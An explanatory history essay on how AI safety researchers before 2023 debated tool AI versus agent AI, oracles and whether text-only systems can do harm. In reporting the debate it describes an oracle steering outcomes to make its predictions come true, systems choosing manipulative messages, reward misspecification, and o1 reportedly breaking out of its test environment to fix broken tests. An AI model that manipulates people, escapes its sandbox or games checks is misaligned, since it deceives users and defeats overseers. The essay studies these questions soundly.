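# How AI Safety Researchers Responded to Language-Model Agents Before 2023

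## Language models, agents and the people who worried about them

A language model is a system trained to predict the next piece of text. In a language-model agent, a program gives the model a goal, carries out the actions it proposes and feeds the results back to it. Before 2023, a few people proposed such agents and a few laboratories built them. By then, AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, had been arguing for about ten years, starting before language models arrived, over whether useful AI would only answer questions or would also act.

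### How language models learn

A language model is trained on a large body of text. Given any stretch of that text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each "token", which is a word or part of one). Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) write the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it. For the text "rain fell hard", that is p(rain) × p(fell | rain) × p(hard | rain fell). If these values are 0.001, 0.05 and 0.1, the text has a probability of five in a million. To generate text, a program picks a next word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

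Training on this simple objective produced more capable models than many people expected. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could produce rough summaries and translations without any training for those tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A person could often give GPT-3 a new task without changing its parameters, by putting an instruction and some examples, typically 10 to 100, into its prompt, the text it has to continue.

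Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters. Engineers take a model already trained on general text and train it further on a smaller set of examples of a particular task. Brown and colleagues put the usual number at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI (2022) explained in its announcement of ChatGPT that human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and that it fine-tuned a model on these conversations. The model still predicted text, but it now predicted what a helpful assistant would write.

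In reinforcement learning, a system is trained with a reward for what it does and does not need a correct answer to copy. The system follows a policy, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes as a mapping from available information and the task to actions. Training changes the policy so that it earns more reward. The reward can be as simple as the one Ahn and colleagues used, which gave a robot 1 at the end of an attempt if it had carried out the command and 0 if it had not. It can also combine several measures, such as success, time taken, energy used and safety.

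OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a version of this called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Trainers ranked alternative responses by quality, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as the reward. In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. This was a small, harmless case of a problem that safety researchers had long connected with reinforcement learning, in which the system learns what the reward measures, which may differ from what its designers meant.

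### What turns a model into an agent

An agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard formal version. At each time step t, the agent receives an observation from its environment and takes an action aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), where the context cₜ contains all earlier observations and actions plus the newest observation.

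A language model by itself fits this description badly, because it only outputs text and receives nothing back from the world. Its makers saw early that this might change. In the limitations section of their paper, Brown and colleagues suggested that useful products such as virtual assistants might be better seen as taking "goal-directed actions" than as only making predictions.

The missing piece is an ordinary program, the agent loop. It has four parts:

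- a goal, which a person writes in plain language;
- a model call, in which the program sends the goal and the story so far to the language model and receives text;
- a tool, such as a search engine, an email account or a robot arm, which the program operates as the text directs;
- a fed-back result, which the program adds to the text for the next model call.

To see how the parts work, suppose the goal is "Find out whether the town library is open this Sunday and email the answer to Dana."

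1. The model produces: "I need the opening hours. Search: town library opening hours." The program runs the search and adds the result to the text: "Monday to Saturday 9 to 5. Sundays: see winter notice."
2. The model produces: "The notice should settle it. Open: winter notice." The program fetches the page and adds: "Closed on Sundays until March."
3. The model produces: "It is closed. Email Dana: The library is closed this Sunday." The program sends the email, adds "Message sent" and stops, because its author told it to stop after one message.

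Researchers call the sentences that begin "I need" or "It is closed" a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. These sentences have no effect outside the text, but the email does. The model produced both by continuing a piece of text, and without the surrounding program its output would have been only a short story about a library. Whether a model is part of an agent therefore depends partly on code that somebody else may write later. In ReAct's main experiments, Yao and colleagues used an existing model without further training and put one to six worked examples in its prompt.

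Builders handled the results fed back to the model in different ways. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) started each model call afresh, with a written summary as the only memory of earlier steps. ReAct kept the earlier thoughts, actions and observations in the context. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper about industrial 3D printing, still describes ReAct's sequence of thought, tool call and observation as a general paradigm.

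### The systems, in order

Eight systems come up repeatedly in this history, and two of them need an introduction. Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) presented the start-up's model, which clicks, types and scrolls in a web browser to carry out a typed request. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted at the launch that the chatbot turned away questions about current topics, citing a lack of internet access.

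| Date | System | Builder | What it was | Agent loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | Language model with 1.5 billion parameters; OpenAI at first held back the full version over fears of misuse | No |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI (Brown and colleagues) | Language model with 175 billion parameters that picks up tasks from examples in its prompt | No |
| December 2021 | WebGPT | OpenAI (Nakano and colleagues) | GPT-3, fine-tuned to search and read the web before answering a question | Yes |
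| April 2022 | SayCan | Google and Everyday Robots (Ahn and colleagues) | Language model that helps choose a kitchen robot's next step | Yes, though the model received only the list of steps so far; a separate component judged the scene |
| May 2022 | Gato | DeepMind | One network trained on 604 tasks, including chat, image captions and Atari games | In part: it acted on what it observed, but through training on such tasks, without added tools |
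| 14 September 2022 | ACT-1 | Adept | Model that operates a web browser on request | Yes |
| October 2022 | ReAct | Princeton and Google (Yao and colleagues) | Prompting method that alternates written reasoning with actions | Yes |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Chatbot fine-tuned with human feedback | No: a person read each answer and decided what to do |

Four systems with a full loop appeared between December 2021 and October 2022. ChatGPT, which made language models famous a few weeks later, did not have such a loop. The table is a selection, and Yao and colleagues cite other work from 2020 onwards on language models that plan or act in interactive environments.

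### Who the AI safety researchers were

Between 2012 and 2022, AI safety grew from a small circle of people into a small research field. The older organisations were independent or university institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley worked mainly on theory, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford combined philosophy with policy, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Two non-profits, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, started in 2021.

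The other part worked inside the companies that built the systems. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI, which started in 2015, both had safety teams. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. The people who built the models were often the same people who worried about them. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later helped found Anthropic, as did Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two names on the GPT-3 paper. A talk abstract from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes a community spread across the technology industry, academia and policy organisations.

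"Alignment", the field's central technical problem, means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Much of the field's vocabulary is older than any capable language model. Tool AI reports information or options and leaves the action to a person. An oracle AI only answers questions, and writers often imagined it as extremely intelligent. Boxing means limiting a system's access to the outside world. An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with many other goals, such as getting money or computing power. In 2021 DeepMind researchers added "language agent", for a system that acts only by producing text, and "delegate agent", for one that acts in the world on a person's behalf. Since 2023 "language agent" has usually meant a language model inside an agent loop, which can mislead readers of the older texts.

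How the field divided its own work tells something about where language-model agents fitted. Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected the field's writings and let a computer sort them into groups. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises the five groups that came out:

- agent alignment, about systems that act in simulated or real environments, usually after reinforcement learning;
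- foundational theory;
- tool alignment, about systems that are not agents, with large language models among them;
- AI governance;
- value alignment, about how to extract and respect human preferences.

A language model in an agent loop belongs under both agent alignment and tool alignment. The sorting, which groups texts by their words, suggests that in mid-2022 people who worked on agents and people who worked on language models were often reading different papers. It does not prove that researchers overlooked language models in agent loops, because it does not show what they expected.

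### Why the argument survives in posts and comments

Much of the discussion took place on two websites. LessWrong, which began in 2009, is a forum about reasoning and AI where anyone can open an account and write. The Alignment Forum, which followed in 2018, is a smaller sister site for alignment research, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Kirchner and colleagues found that the Alignment Forum and arXiv, a server for papers that have not yet passed peer review, together held a large portion of published alignment research.

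AI safety researchers often posted their work on forums instead of publishing it in journals, partly because forums were faster. Kirchner and colleagues note that researchers spread their ideas across different media to exchange them more quickly, which made the field hard for newcomers to follow. A forum post goes online the same day and can draw objections within hours, while a journal article may take a year. The subject was also hard to publish on, because before 2020 a paper on the dangers of language-model agents would have described something nobody had built, and most computer science journals look for papers that report results. Researchers also stayed outside academia partly by choice. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that those who worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and that in escaping academia's drawbacks they may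 have lost some of its strengths.

Comment threads are useful to historians because they record objections, replies and sometimes concessions, all with names and dates, while a journal article usually shows only the final position. However, the posts are uneven in quality. No reviewer checked them, and an author can rewrite a post years later.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a widely read essay on GPT-3 by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, records a reaction from the time, including his complaint that GPT-3 met with "remarkably little interest from researchers". This is the impression of someone who thought the result momentous, and he offers no count to support it. The page has also changed since then, and its introduction now links to *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, which came out in 2024 and 2025. A passage is good evidence of what Branwen thought in 2020 only if it appears in an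 archived copy from that year.

### What the record leaves out

The public record omits most private discussion. The safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic talked in meetings, internal documents and chat channels that outsiders cannot read. They had reasons to keep some of their worries private, since describing a dangerous system in public may help somebody build it. Occasionally a summary became public. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that some participants in a discussion of GPT-3 were optimistic about still larger models, but it does not name them, using phrases such as "several participants" and "one participant remarked". If the public record contains no discussion of language-model agents by a laboratory's safety team, that is only weak evidence that the team never discussed them.

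Famous posts have too much influence on accounts of what AI safety researchers believed. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the forum version of a study by Kirchner and colleagues, reports a long-tailed distribution of articles per researcher, with a few people writing a great deal and most writing little. Later readers then link to the best-known pieces by the most prolific authors, and treat those few people's views as the whole field's. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, many of whom held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected, and concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might infer. The sample is small, and the interviews took place after ChatGPT's release, when opinions may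 have changed. Still, the finding is a reason to be suspicious of claims about what "the field believed" when the evidence is three popular posts.

Even paper counts can mislead. The same forum post says its authors were surprised by an apparent decline in alignment papers on arXiv in recent years, which they traced to a fault in their data and corrected.

Hindsight is the biggest problem in judging these forecasts, because everyone now knows that language-model agents worked. Suppose that 200 forum users each made one bold guess about the future of AI, and that each guess had a one-in-twenty chance of coming true. About ten would come true by luck alone. People would later link to those ten posts and forget the other 190, making the ten users seem unusually foresighted. A correct forecast deserves more credit if the forecaster also described how the technology would work, said roughly when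 it would arrive, and had a reasonable record on other forecasts. Branwen had taken the idea of ever larger models more seriously than most, but his essay says that he had expected a smaller GPT-3 and that its results surprised him too.

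## Whether useful AI would remain a passive tool

The distinction between tools and agents, which researchers later applied to language models, comes from a charity review. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong on 11 May 2012, explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell would not recommend the institute, which was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Karnofsky, 2012). Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, wrote the post after people had repeatedly asked GiveWell about the institute.

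As Karnofsky understood it, the institute thought somebody might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, within 20 to 100 years. The AGI would have a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and would reshape the world to maximize that score. Nobody would be able to stop it, so the institute believed researchers had to work out a "Friendly" utility function, one reasonably in line with what humans want, before anybody built one.

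Karnofsky doubted that this could work. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. He admitted he had no tight argument for this number. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

His alternative was to build AI that leaves the acting to people. The argument has five steps:

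1. Existing software can nearly always run as a tool. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one and leaves the driving to a person. It has no reason to trick the user.
2. In such software, working out the best action is a separate step from carrying it out, so programmers can keep the first step and replace the second with a display.
3. Intelligence in general probably has the same structure: consider several possible actions, score each, and only then act.
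4. A tool version of AGI is therefore possible, and people should expect it by default.
5. This tool would be far safer than an agent and still extraordinarily useful. It could even help people work out how to build a safe agent.

Both tools and agents use a fixed set of data to score possible actions and find the one with the highest score. A tool then displays that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky concluded that by preparing to build Friendly agents, the institute was promoting a more dangerous approach than ordinary software development.

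The step about intelligence in general has the least support. Karnofsky called it an intuition and said he was not highly confident in it. Language models later showed that proposing actions can be separated from taking them, as in the library example above. This does not support his conclusion much, because a programmer who can replace "execute" with "display" can also reverse that change, which may take only a few lines of code.

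People who discuss tool AI often run three claims together:

- a tool is safer than an agent of similar ability;
- tools are sufficient for what people want from AI;
- people will stop at tools and not go on to build agents.

Karnofsky argued that tools are safer and would be sufficient for a great deal, but he did not claim that people would stop at them. Some critics had told him that developers would build agents to gain power quickly and outrun rival teams. He replied that a programmer who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of shortsighted greed, and would be unlikely to wait for a theory of Friendliness either. He thought the right response would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. In replying this way, he was accepting, at least for the sake of argument, that somebody would build agents even if tools were both safer and sufficient.

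He also answered the objection that a tool must act in order to collect data. He wrote that a tool can take its existing data as fixed and explain to a person why it recommends collecting more. Over time, people could give it more autonomy by letting it skip human review of particular steps once they had seen those steps work as intended. This is a sensible way to introduce automation, but it can also gradually turn a tool into an agent without anyone deciding to build one.

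Another objection was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. Karnofsky disagreed with both claims. He argued that a tool could improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop, leaving a better tool. He also expected that any software capable of this kind of self-improvement would already be powerful enough to be a useful tool.

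### Yudkowsky's reply

The institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the post and generally agreed that its complaints, including the one about tools, were either correct or had no clear answer in the institute's writings. By September 2012, both Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had published responses.

In an older passage that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals "in order to decide how to think". He said it has to choose what knowledge to acquire and which of the countless possible answers to look at. Karnofsky found the passage vague and thought it ignored the comparison with ordinary software.

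In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky attacked Karnofsky's comparison with a route planner. Karnofsky had imagined a program that scores every possible action, but no route planner checks every possible route. It uses shortcuts, and the route it suggests depends partly on which shortcuts its programmers chose. For harder problems, a planner may have to invent its methods. Yudkowsky pointed out that people needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to get a computer to solve any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. A tool that improved on human planning in general would have to do original research and write its own programs, and would no longer look much like a program that does a simple calculation and displays the result.

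He also thought that the display was harder to build than it sounds. Suppose that the tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer. If nobody can check the prediction, the user has to trust it. The designers might then tell the program to prefer plans that users understand, or explanations that bring users' beliefs closer to the truth. But the program would then be choosing its words for their effect on a person. Yudkowsky repeated a forum commenter's example in which a program, asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, convinces the patient that death is certain, and the patient's despair makes the prediction come true at no cost.

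Finally, Yudkowsky disputed that software normally makes suggestions rather than acting on its own. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice the software that shows them options because that is the software they look at.

These points bear mainly on whether a very powerful tool would be safe. Yudkowsky argued only that tool AI was not obviously the right design and that choosing it would require the same specialists. Several readers complained that he had picked an extreme version, a planner more capable than all of humanity, and ignored ordinary ones. That complaint is fair for a system like GPT-3, whose answers people could often check, but it becomes weaker as systems become more capable than their users.

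Karnofsky and Yudkowsky continued the discussion in the comments. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps does not reason as he does and that he could not read its internal workings, yet a good interface makes its results clear. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the program that won Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought the reasons for any of its predictions would be much harder to work out. Karnofsky expected that its builders had good interfaces for that purpose. Neither had checked, and Karnofsky concluded that they disagreed about how often an interface can make software comprehensible.

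### Why users might prefer agents

Gwern Branwen, who also wrote about GPT-3, focused on competition rather than safety in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents will beat tools because they are worth more to their users and because the freedom to choose actions makes a system more intelligent. Commenters later applied the essay to WebGPT. The current version mentions GPT-3 and GPT-4, so its remarks about language models are not forecasts from 2016.

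The first argument is economic. People seldom want advice for its own sake. An investor, for example, wants money more than stock tips. A person who approves every step also slows the process down. Gwern illustrated this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a human takes up a share h of the total time, even infinitely fast software can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. When the human accounts for half of the time a trading decision takes, the software can at most double the speed. As the software gets faster, the human accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay.

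Gwern also gave an example in which the human eventually made the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players left most of the play to the program and picked among its suggestions. He wrote that human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games from around 2007, and that by the time of his writing people mainly prepared openings. Chess is a favourable case for his argument, because the rules never change and a bad move harms nobody. He accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents elsewhere, but he expected the pressure to adopt them to remain.

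The second argument draws on Yudkowsky's older point that thinking involves choices. A system can choose which part of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run. Gwern collected many machine-learning results in which such choices help. In active learning, for example, a system selects the examples it would learn most from. On a simple problem, this reduces the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

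For example, a material's melting point might be anywhere on a scale with 1,000 steps. Finding the right step takes on the order of 1,000 tests if the temperatures are chosen at random. Ten tests are enough if each is halfway between the highest temperature known to be too low and the lowest known to be high enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Another of his examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that appeared in no human game.

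Gwern also offered a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing but communicate. He added the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. The proof covers only performance, and gives no reason to think that the agent is as safe or that the extra performance is worth its drawbacks.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, reached a similar conclusion by another route. Suppose somebody asks a tool AI for the best plan that stays within the owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which is smart and potentially powerful, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge of carrying it out. This argument requires only that the tool search for good plans, not that it have goals of its own.

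### Example: a map application that also drives

A commuter with a 40-minute drive to work might use a map application that only displays routes. An improved version might find a route three minutes shorter, while a version that also drives the car would free all 40 minutes for something else. Most commuters would presumably pay more for the version that drives, if it drives well, as the economic argument implies.

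If a displayed route leads to a flooded road, the driver can see the water and turn round. The driver is a real safeguard, though a weaker one than it seems, because people who rely on directions every day check them less. If the car is driving itself, its sensors and software have to catch the error, and a mistake can kill somebody. The example therefore supports Karnofsky on safety and Gwern on demand, and their positions are compatible.

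To illustrate the argument about intelligence, suppose that there are two routes. The main road always takes 20 minutes. Nobody has recorded a trip on the back lane, and the application estimates a one-in-three chance that it takes 12 minutes and a two-in-three chance that it takes 26. The lane's expected time is therefore (12 + 26 + 26)/3, or about 21.3 minutes. An application that always displays the route with the lowest expected time will keep recommending the main road and never learn whether the lane is faster.

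A system that controls the car can try the lane once, which makes that trip about 1.3 minutes longer on average. If the lane is fast, which happens one time in three, every later trip is eight minutes shorter, so the expected saving over 100 later trips is about 267 minutes. The system can find out whether the lane is fast only because it can choose an action in order to learn from it.

The application does not need to control the steering wheel to experiment on drivers. It could show the lane to one user in a thousand and measure how long the trip takes. Gwern makes this point about the real Google Maps in a footnote, noting that it receives location data from its users. He has little doubt that Google constantly runs experiments on them to increase usage. Their driving changes the traffic that the application then measures. He concludes that Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, had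 become a "secret agent" with a hidden reward, whatever its designers intended.

This conclusion makes the distinction between tools and agents less clear, but it also weakens the case for giving systems much autonomy, because the application gets most of the benefit from a very limited choice about which route to display. Critics of the essay have made a similar objection to its machine-learning examples, arguing that a program that picks its own training examples is very different from one that pursues a project in the world. Another objection is that language models acquired most of their ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing any of it. GPT-3 is a serious counterexample to the idea that tools will be much less intelligent than agents, but it does not affect the economic argument, because a capable tool is also a good component for an agent.

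### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the whole debate was based on the wrong picture of advanced AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) collects documents he had circulated from December 2016 onwards. He called his model Comprehensive AI Services, where a service is the performance of a task, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part.

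Drexler reasoned that research and development is a collection of tasks, and that developers would automate more of them as AI improved, including the tasks involved in making better AI. Eventually, some services would develop new services whenever people asked for them. The system as a whole could then do anything that an AGI could do, although no single part could do everything or would have a plan for the world. Drexler summarized this with the slogan that the "C" for comprehensive does the work of the "G" in AGI, in slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico titled *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019).

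His favourite example was translation. A superb translator would need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human psychology, but its task is only to turn one text into another. If developers train the system for both quality and efficiency, training penalizes any computation it uses for something other than translating. The system can therefore have broad knowledge without developing broad goals.

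Drexler applied the same reasoning to cancer research. Other safety researchers had warned that an AGI with the single goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that nobody would automate cancer research as a single task. Separate systems would model cells, run experiments, compare proposals and manage projects, and people would oversee treatment and experiments on living subjects, because the law already requires it.

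Drexler accepted that the need for speed would favour direct control by AI in missile defence and financial trading. In strategy, he argued, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader could read a short menu and choose in seconds. He expected senior people to keep their authority unless somebody forced them out. His argument is plausible for heads of state, but it applies less clearly to the millions of small decisions, such as which email to send next, that people may be glad to give up.

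Drexler responded to Yudkowsky's worry about manipulative advice by distinguishing two ways a system could choose what to tell a client. It could choose the message m with the best expected result, E[result | message m]. This rewards manipulation. For example, a map application could exaggerate the traffic on one road to make the driver take another. Or the system could estimate E[result | action a] for each option and report the estimates, without considering how likely the client is to follow them. The second method gives the system no reason to manipulate the client. Drexler warned that competition might still favour systems with perversely appealing messages. YouTube had moved in this direction by 2019. Gwern reports that a researcher that year credited its new recommendation system with leading users towards a different state instead of offering them familiar videos.

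Drexler's AI services include agents, which separates his position from Karnofsky's, though the two are easily confused. He had no objection to a self-driving car, which combines planning, perception and guidance services, but he considered a self-modifying AGI agent with open-ended goals unnecessary. Gwern's essay lists Drexler's report as a case for narrow tools winning economically, but Gwern and Drexler disagree less than that suggests. Both expect cars to drive themselves, and they differ on whether anybody gains by giving one system an unlimited task.

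Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, published *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* on 12 January 2019, nine days after the workshop talk. He thought the ideas were important and worth engaging with, but was sceptical of many of the conclusions.

Coordinating the services is a central difficulty. Drexler's complete system includes a service that combines the others behind a seamless interface and, he says, behaves as people might have expected a well-behaved AGI agent to. A user who types a request and gets a finished project may find it hard to tell the system from such an agent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in 2014 that the tasks in a modern economy are too varied, and change too quickly, for special-purpose software to cover them all. Drexler's service for developing services is meant to solve this problem, but it has to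 be very general itself. Bounded services also leave some demand unmet. One reader later pointed out that somebody might want an agent that earns money by any available means, with little supervision.

Drexler acknowledged that his model was "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He also conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and that people would probably build AGI agents unless somebody actively prevented it. But he claimed that tools and bounded agents would be sufficient, would arrive first, and would help control whatever came later.

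Drexler's report had emphasised separate specialists, whereas GPT-3 was one network for many tasks. Four years after the report, he wrote that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but that his abstract model still fitted quite well. This is partly right, since an agent loop that calls a search engine and an email program does coordinate services. But a model that fits both many specialists and one general network does not rule out much.

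### Does coherence imply goals?

Many researchers had a more theoretical reason to expect agents. Suppose a traveller prefers Paris to Rome, Rome to Oslo and Oslo to Paris, and will pay one pound for each exchange of tickets. After three exchanges the traveller has the original ticket and three pounds less. A highly intelligent system would presumably not let itself be exploited this way, so its preferences would be coherent. According to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions of coherence chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. It seems easy to infer from this that such a system would pursue a goal across the whole world.

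Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, argued in December 2018 that the last step does not follow, because the theorem places no limit on what the utility function is about. For any system, one can define a function u(h) over complete histories of the world, where u(h) = 1 if the system behaves in h exactly as it actually would, and u(h) = 0 otherwise. The system then maximises u perfectly, whether it is a chess program, a map application or a robot that only twitches. Karnofsky had also noted in passing in 2012 that one could fit a utility function to any set of actions.

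Coherence therefore does not show that a system is dangerous. One must also give a reason to think that its utility function concerns outcomes in the world, such as money or territory. Shah's argument removes one reason for thinking that advanced systems must have such goals, and it leaves open the possibility that a capable system could be a passive tool. It does not show that advanced systems will lack such goals.

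In January 2019 Shah asked whether people would build goal-directed systems anyway. He pointed out that people's desire for efficient help with their goals is a reason to make the person and the machine goal-directed together, which doesn't require the machine to have goals of its own. A driver with a map application reaches the destination, so the pair is goal-directed even if the application is not. But if the machine becomes much more capable than the person, it makes sense for the person to delegate most decisions to it, and the machine begins to look goal-directed on its own. Shah treated this as a reason to look for other designs and did not consider the outcome inevitable.

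In the same month, on 8 January, Shah published a summary of Drexler's report on LessWrong. Pablo (2022), an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum's topic pages, recommends the summary as very clear. Shah and Drexler had reached a similar position by different reasoning. Neither thought that intelligence alone would turn a tool into an agent, which meant that a lot depended on what people chose to build.

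### What people chose to build

In several ways, ChatGPT was the kind of system Karnofsky had described. It had a wide range of abilities, displayed its answers, and left every action to a person. Its success is good evidence that a general tool is possible and that people find one useful. But it did not work as he had imagined, because its developers had not built a transparent list of options and scores into it.

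Adept already had its browser agent, and the large laboratories later built agents too. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes an argument close to Gwern's economic one, that laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It also makes the stronger claim that training for effectiveness tends to produce agent-like behaviour whether or not the engineers want it. One of its examples is o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Yudkowsky and Soares chose such cases to support a warning, and a few striking incidents cannot show how common the behaviour is.

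The spread of agents counts against the claim that people will settle for tools. It is much weaker evidence that tools would have been insufficient, since people may buy an agent for convenience even when a tool would have been enough. Karnofsky's claim that a tool is safer could also be true even if nobody settles for one.

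## Whether a system that only writes text can do serious harm

Since at least 2012, safety researchers had questioned the claim that a system restricted to text can do hardly any harm, because people read text and then act on it. The claim is a stronger version of Karnofsky's claim that a tool is safer than an agent. On this view, the worst the system can do is give a bad answer, which people can ignore.

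### Oracles that only answer questions

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined how people might use and control an oracle AI. They saw no strong reason to think that AI would stop at human-level intelligence, and a far more intelligent system with flawed goals would have great power over the future. Making such a system safe in general had proved harder than expected, so they looked at oracle AI as a narrower approach.

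Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, list four things that the 2012 paper assumed about the oracle:

- it is boxed on a single physical machine;
- people can reset it;
- it gets background information from a module that it can read but not change;
- it is at least as intelligent as a human.

The first three assumptions remove ways for the oracle to affect the world other than by answering. For example, a reset could stop it from carrying a plan from one conversation to the next. The last assumption makes the answers themselves dangerous, since a system more intelligent than its readers might persuade them to do what it cannot. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. They recommended sensible physical controls and more research on an oracle's motivations. Researchers separately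 disputed whether boxing could work at all.

Bostrom returned to oracles in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a forum summary of the relevant chapter, he warned that people might misuse an oracle even if it worked as intended, and he thought that anyone able to build a good oracle could probably also build a generally capable AI.

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) examines how even a perfectly boxed oracle affects the world through its answers. Suppose an oracle is rewarded for each correct prediction and is asked whether a bank will survive the year. The bank has an 80% chance of surviving if the oracle predicts survival, but a 95% chance of failing if it predicts failure, because customers would withdraw their money. The oracle is more likely to be rewarded if it predicts failure, so it could cause a bank that would probably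 have survived to fail, without being hostile to anyone or having access to anything but a screen.

### The 2016 view that recommendations do little harm

Four years after the oracle paper, the machine-learning researchers Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) were much less worried about text. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, they wanted to study problems that engineers could already experiment on. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper is about accidents, in which a system does harm that its designers did not intend. Its main example is an office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess.

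The remark about text comes in a passage on why accidents were likely to matter more in future. One reason was that AI systems were becoming more autonomous. According to the paper, systems that only give people a recommendation, "such as speech systems, typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", but a machine that controls an industrial process can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

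This single sentence is hedged and unsupported by argument, and it concerns accidents, so it does not cover people who use a system to deceive others. It was reasonable in 2016, when a "speech system" presumably meant something like dictation software, whose mistakes the user can see on the screen. But the contrast with industrial machinery suggests that recommendations are safer because a person can catch an error before anything happens. That protection depends on the person's ability to recognise a bad recommendation, and it was already weak in Yudkowsky's 2012 example of a DNA sequence that nobody could check.

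### DeepMind's language agents

In March 2021, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind set out to challenge the belief that text is nearly harmless, which they attributed in part to the 2016 paper. They wrote that most alignment research had assumed a delegate agent, usually one that acts in the physical world. They wanted to study language agents, which can only produce text, such as GPT-3 and systems that learn to play text-based games by reinforcement learning.

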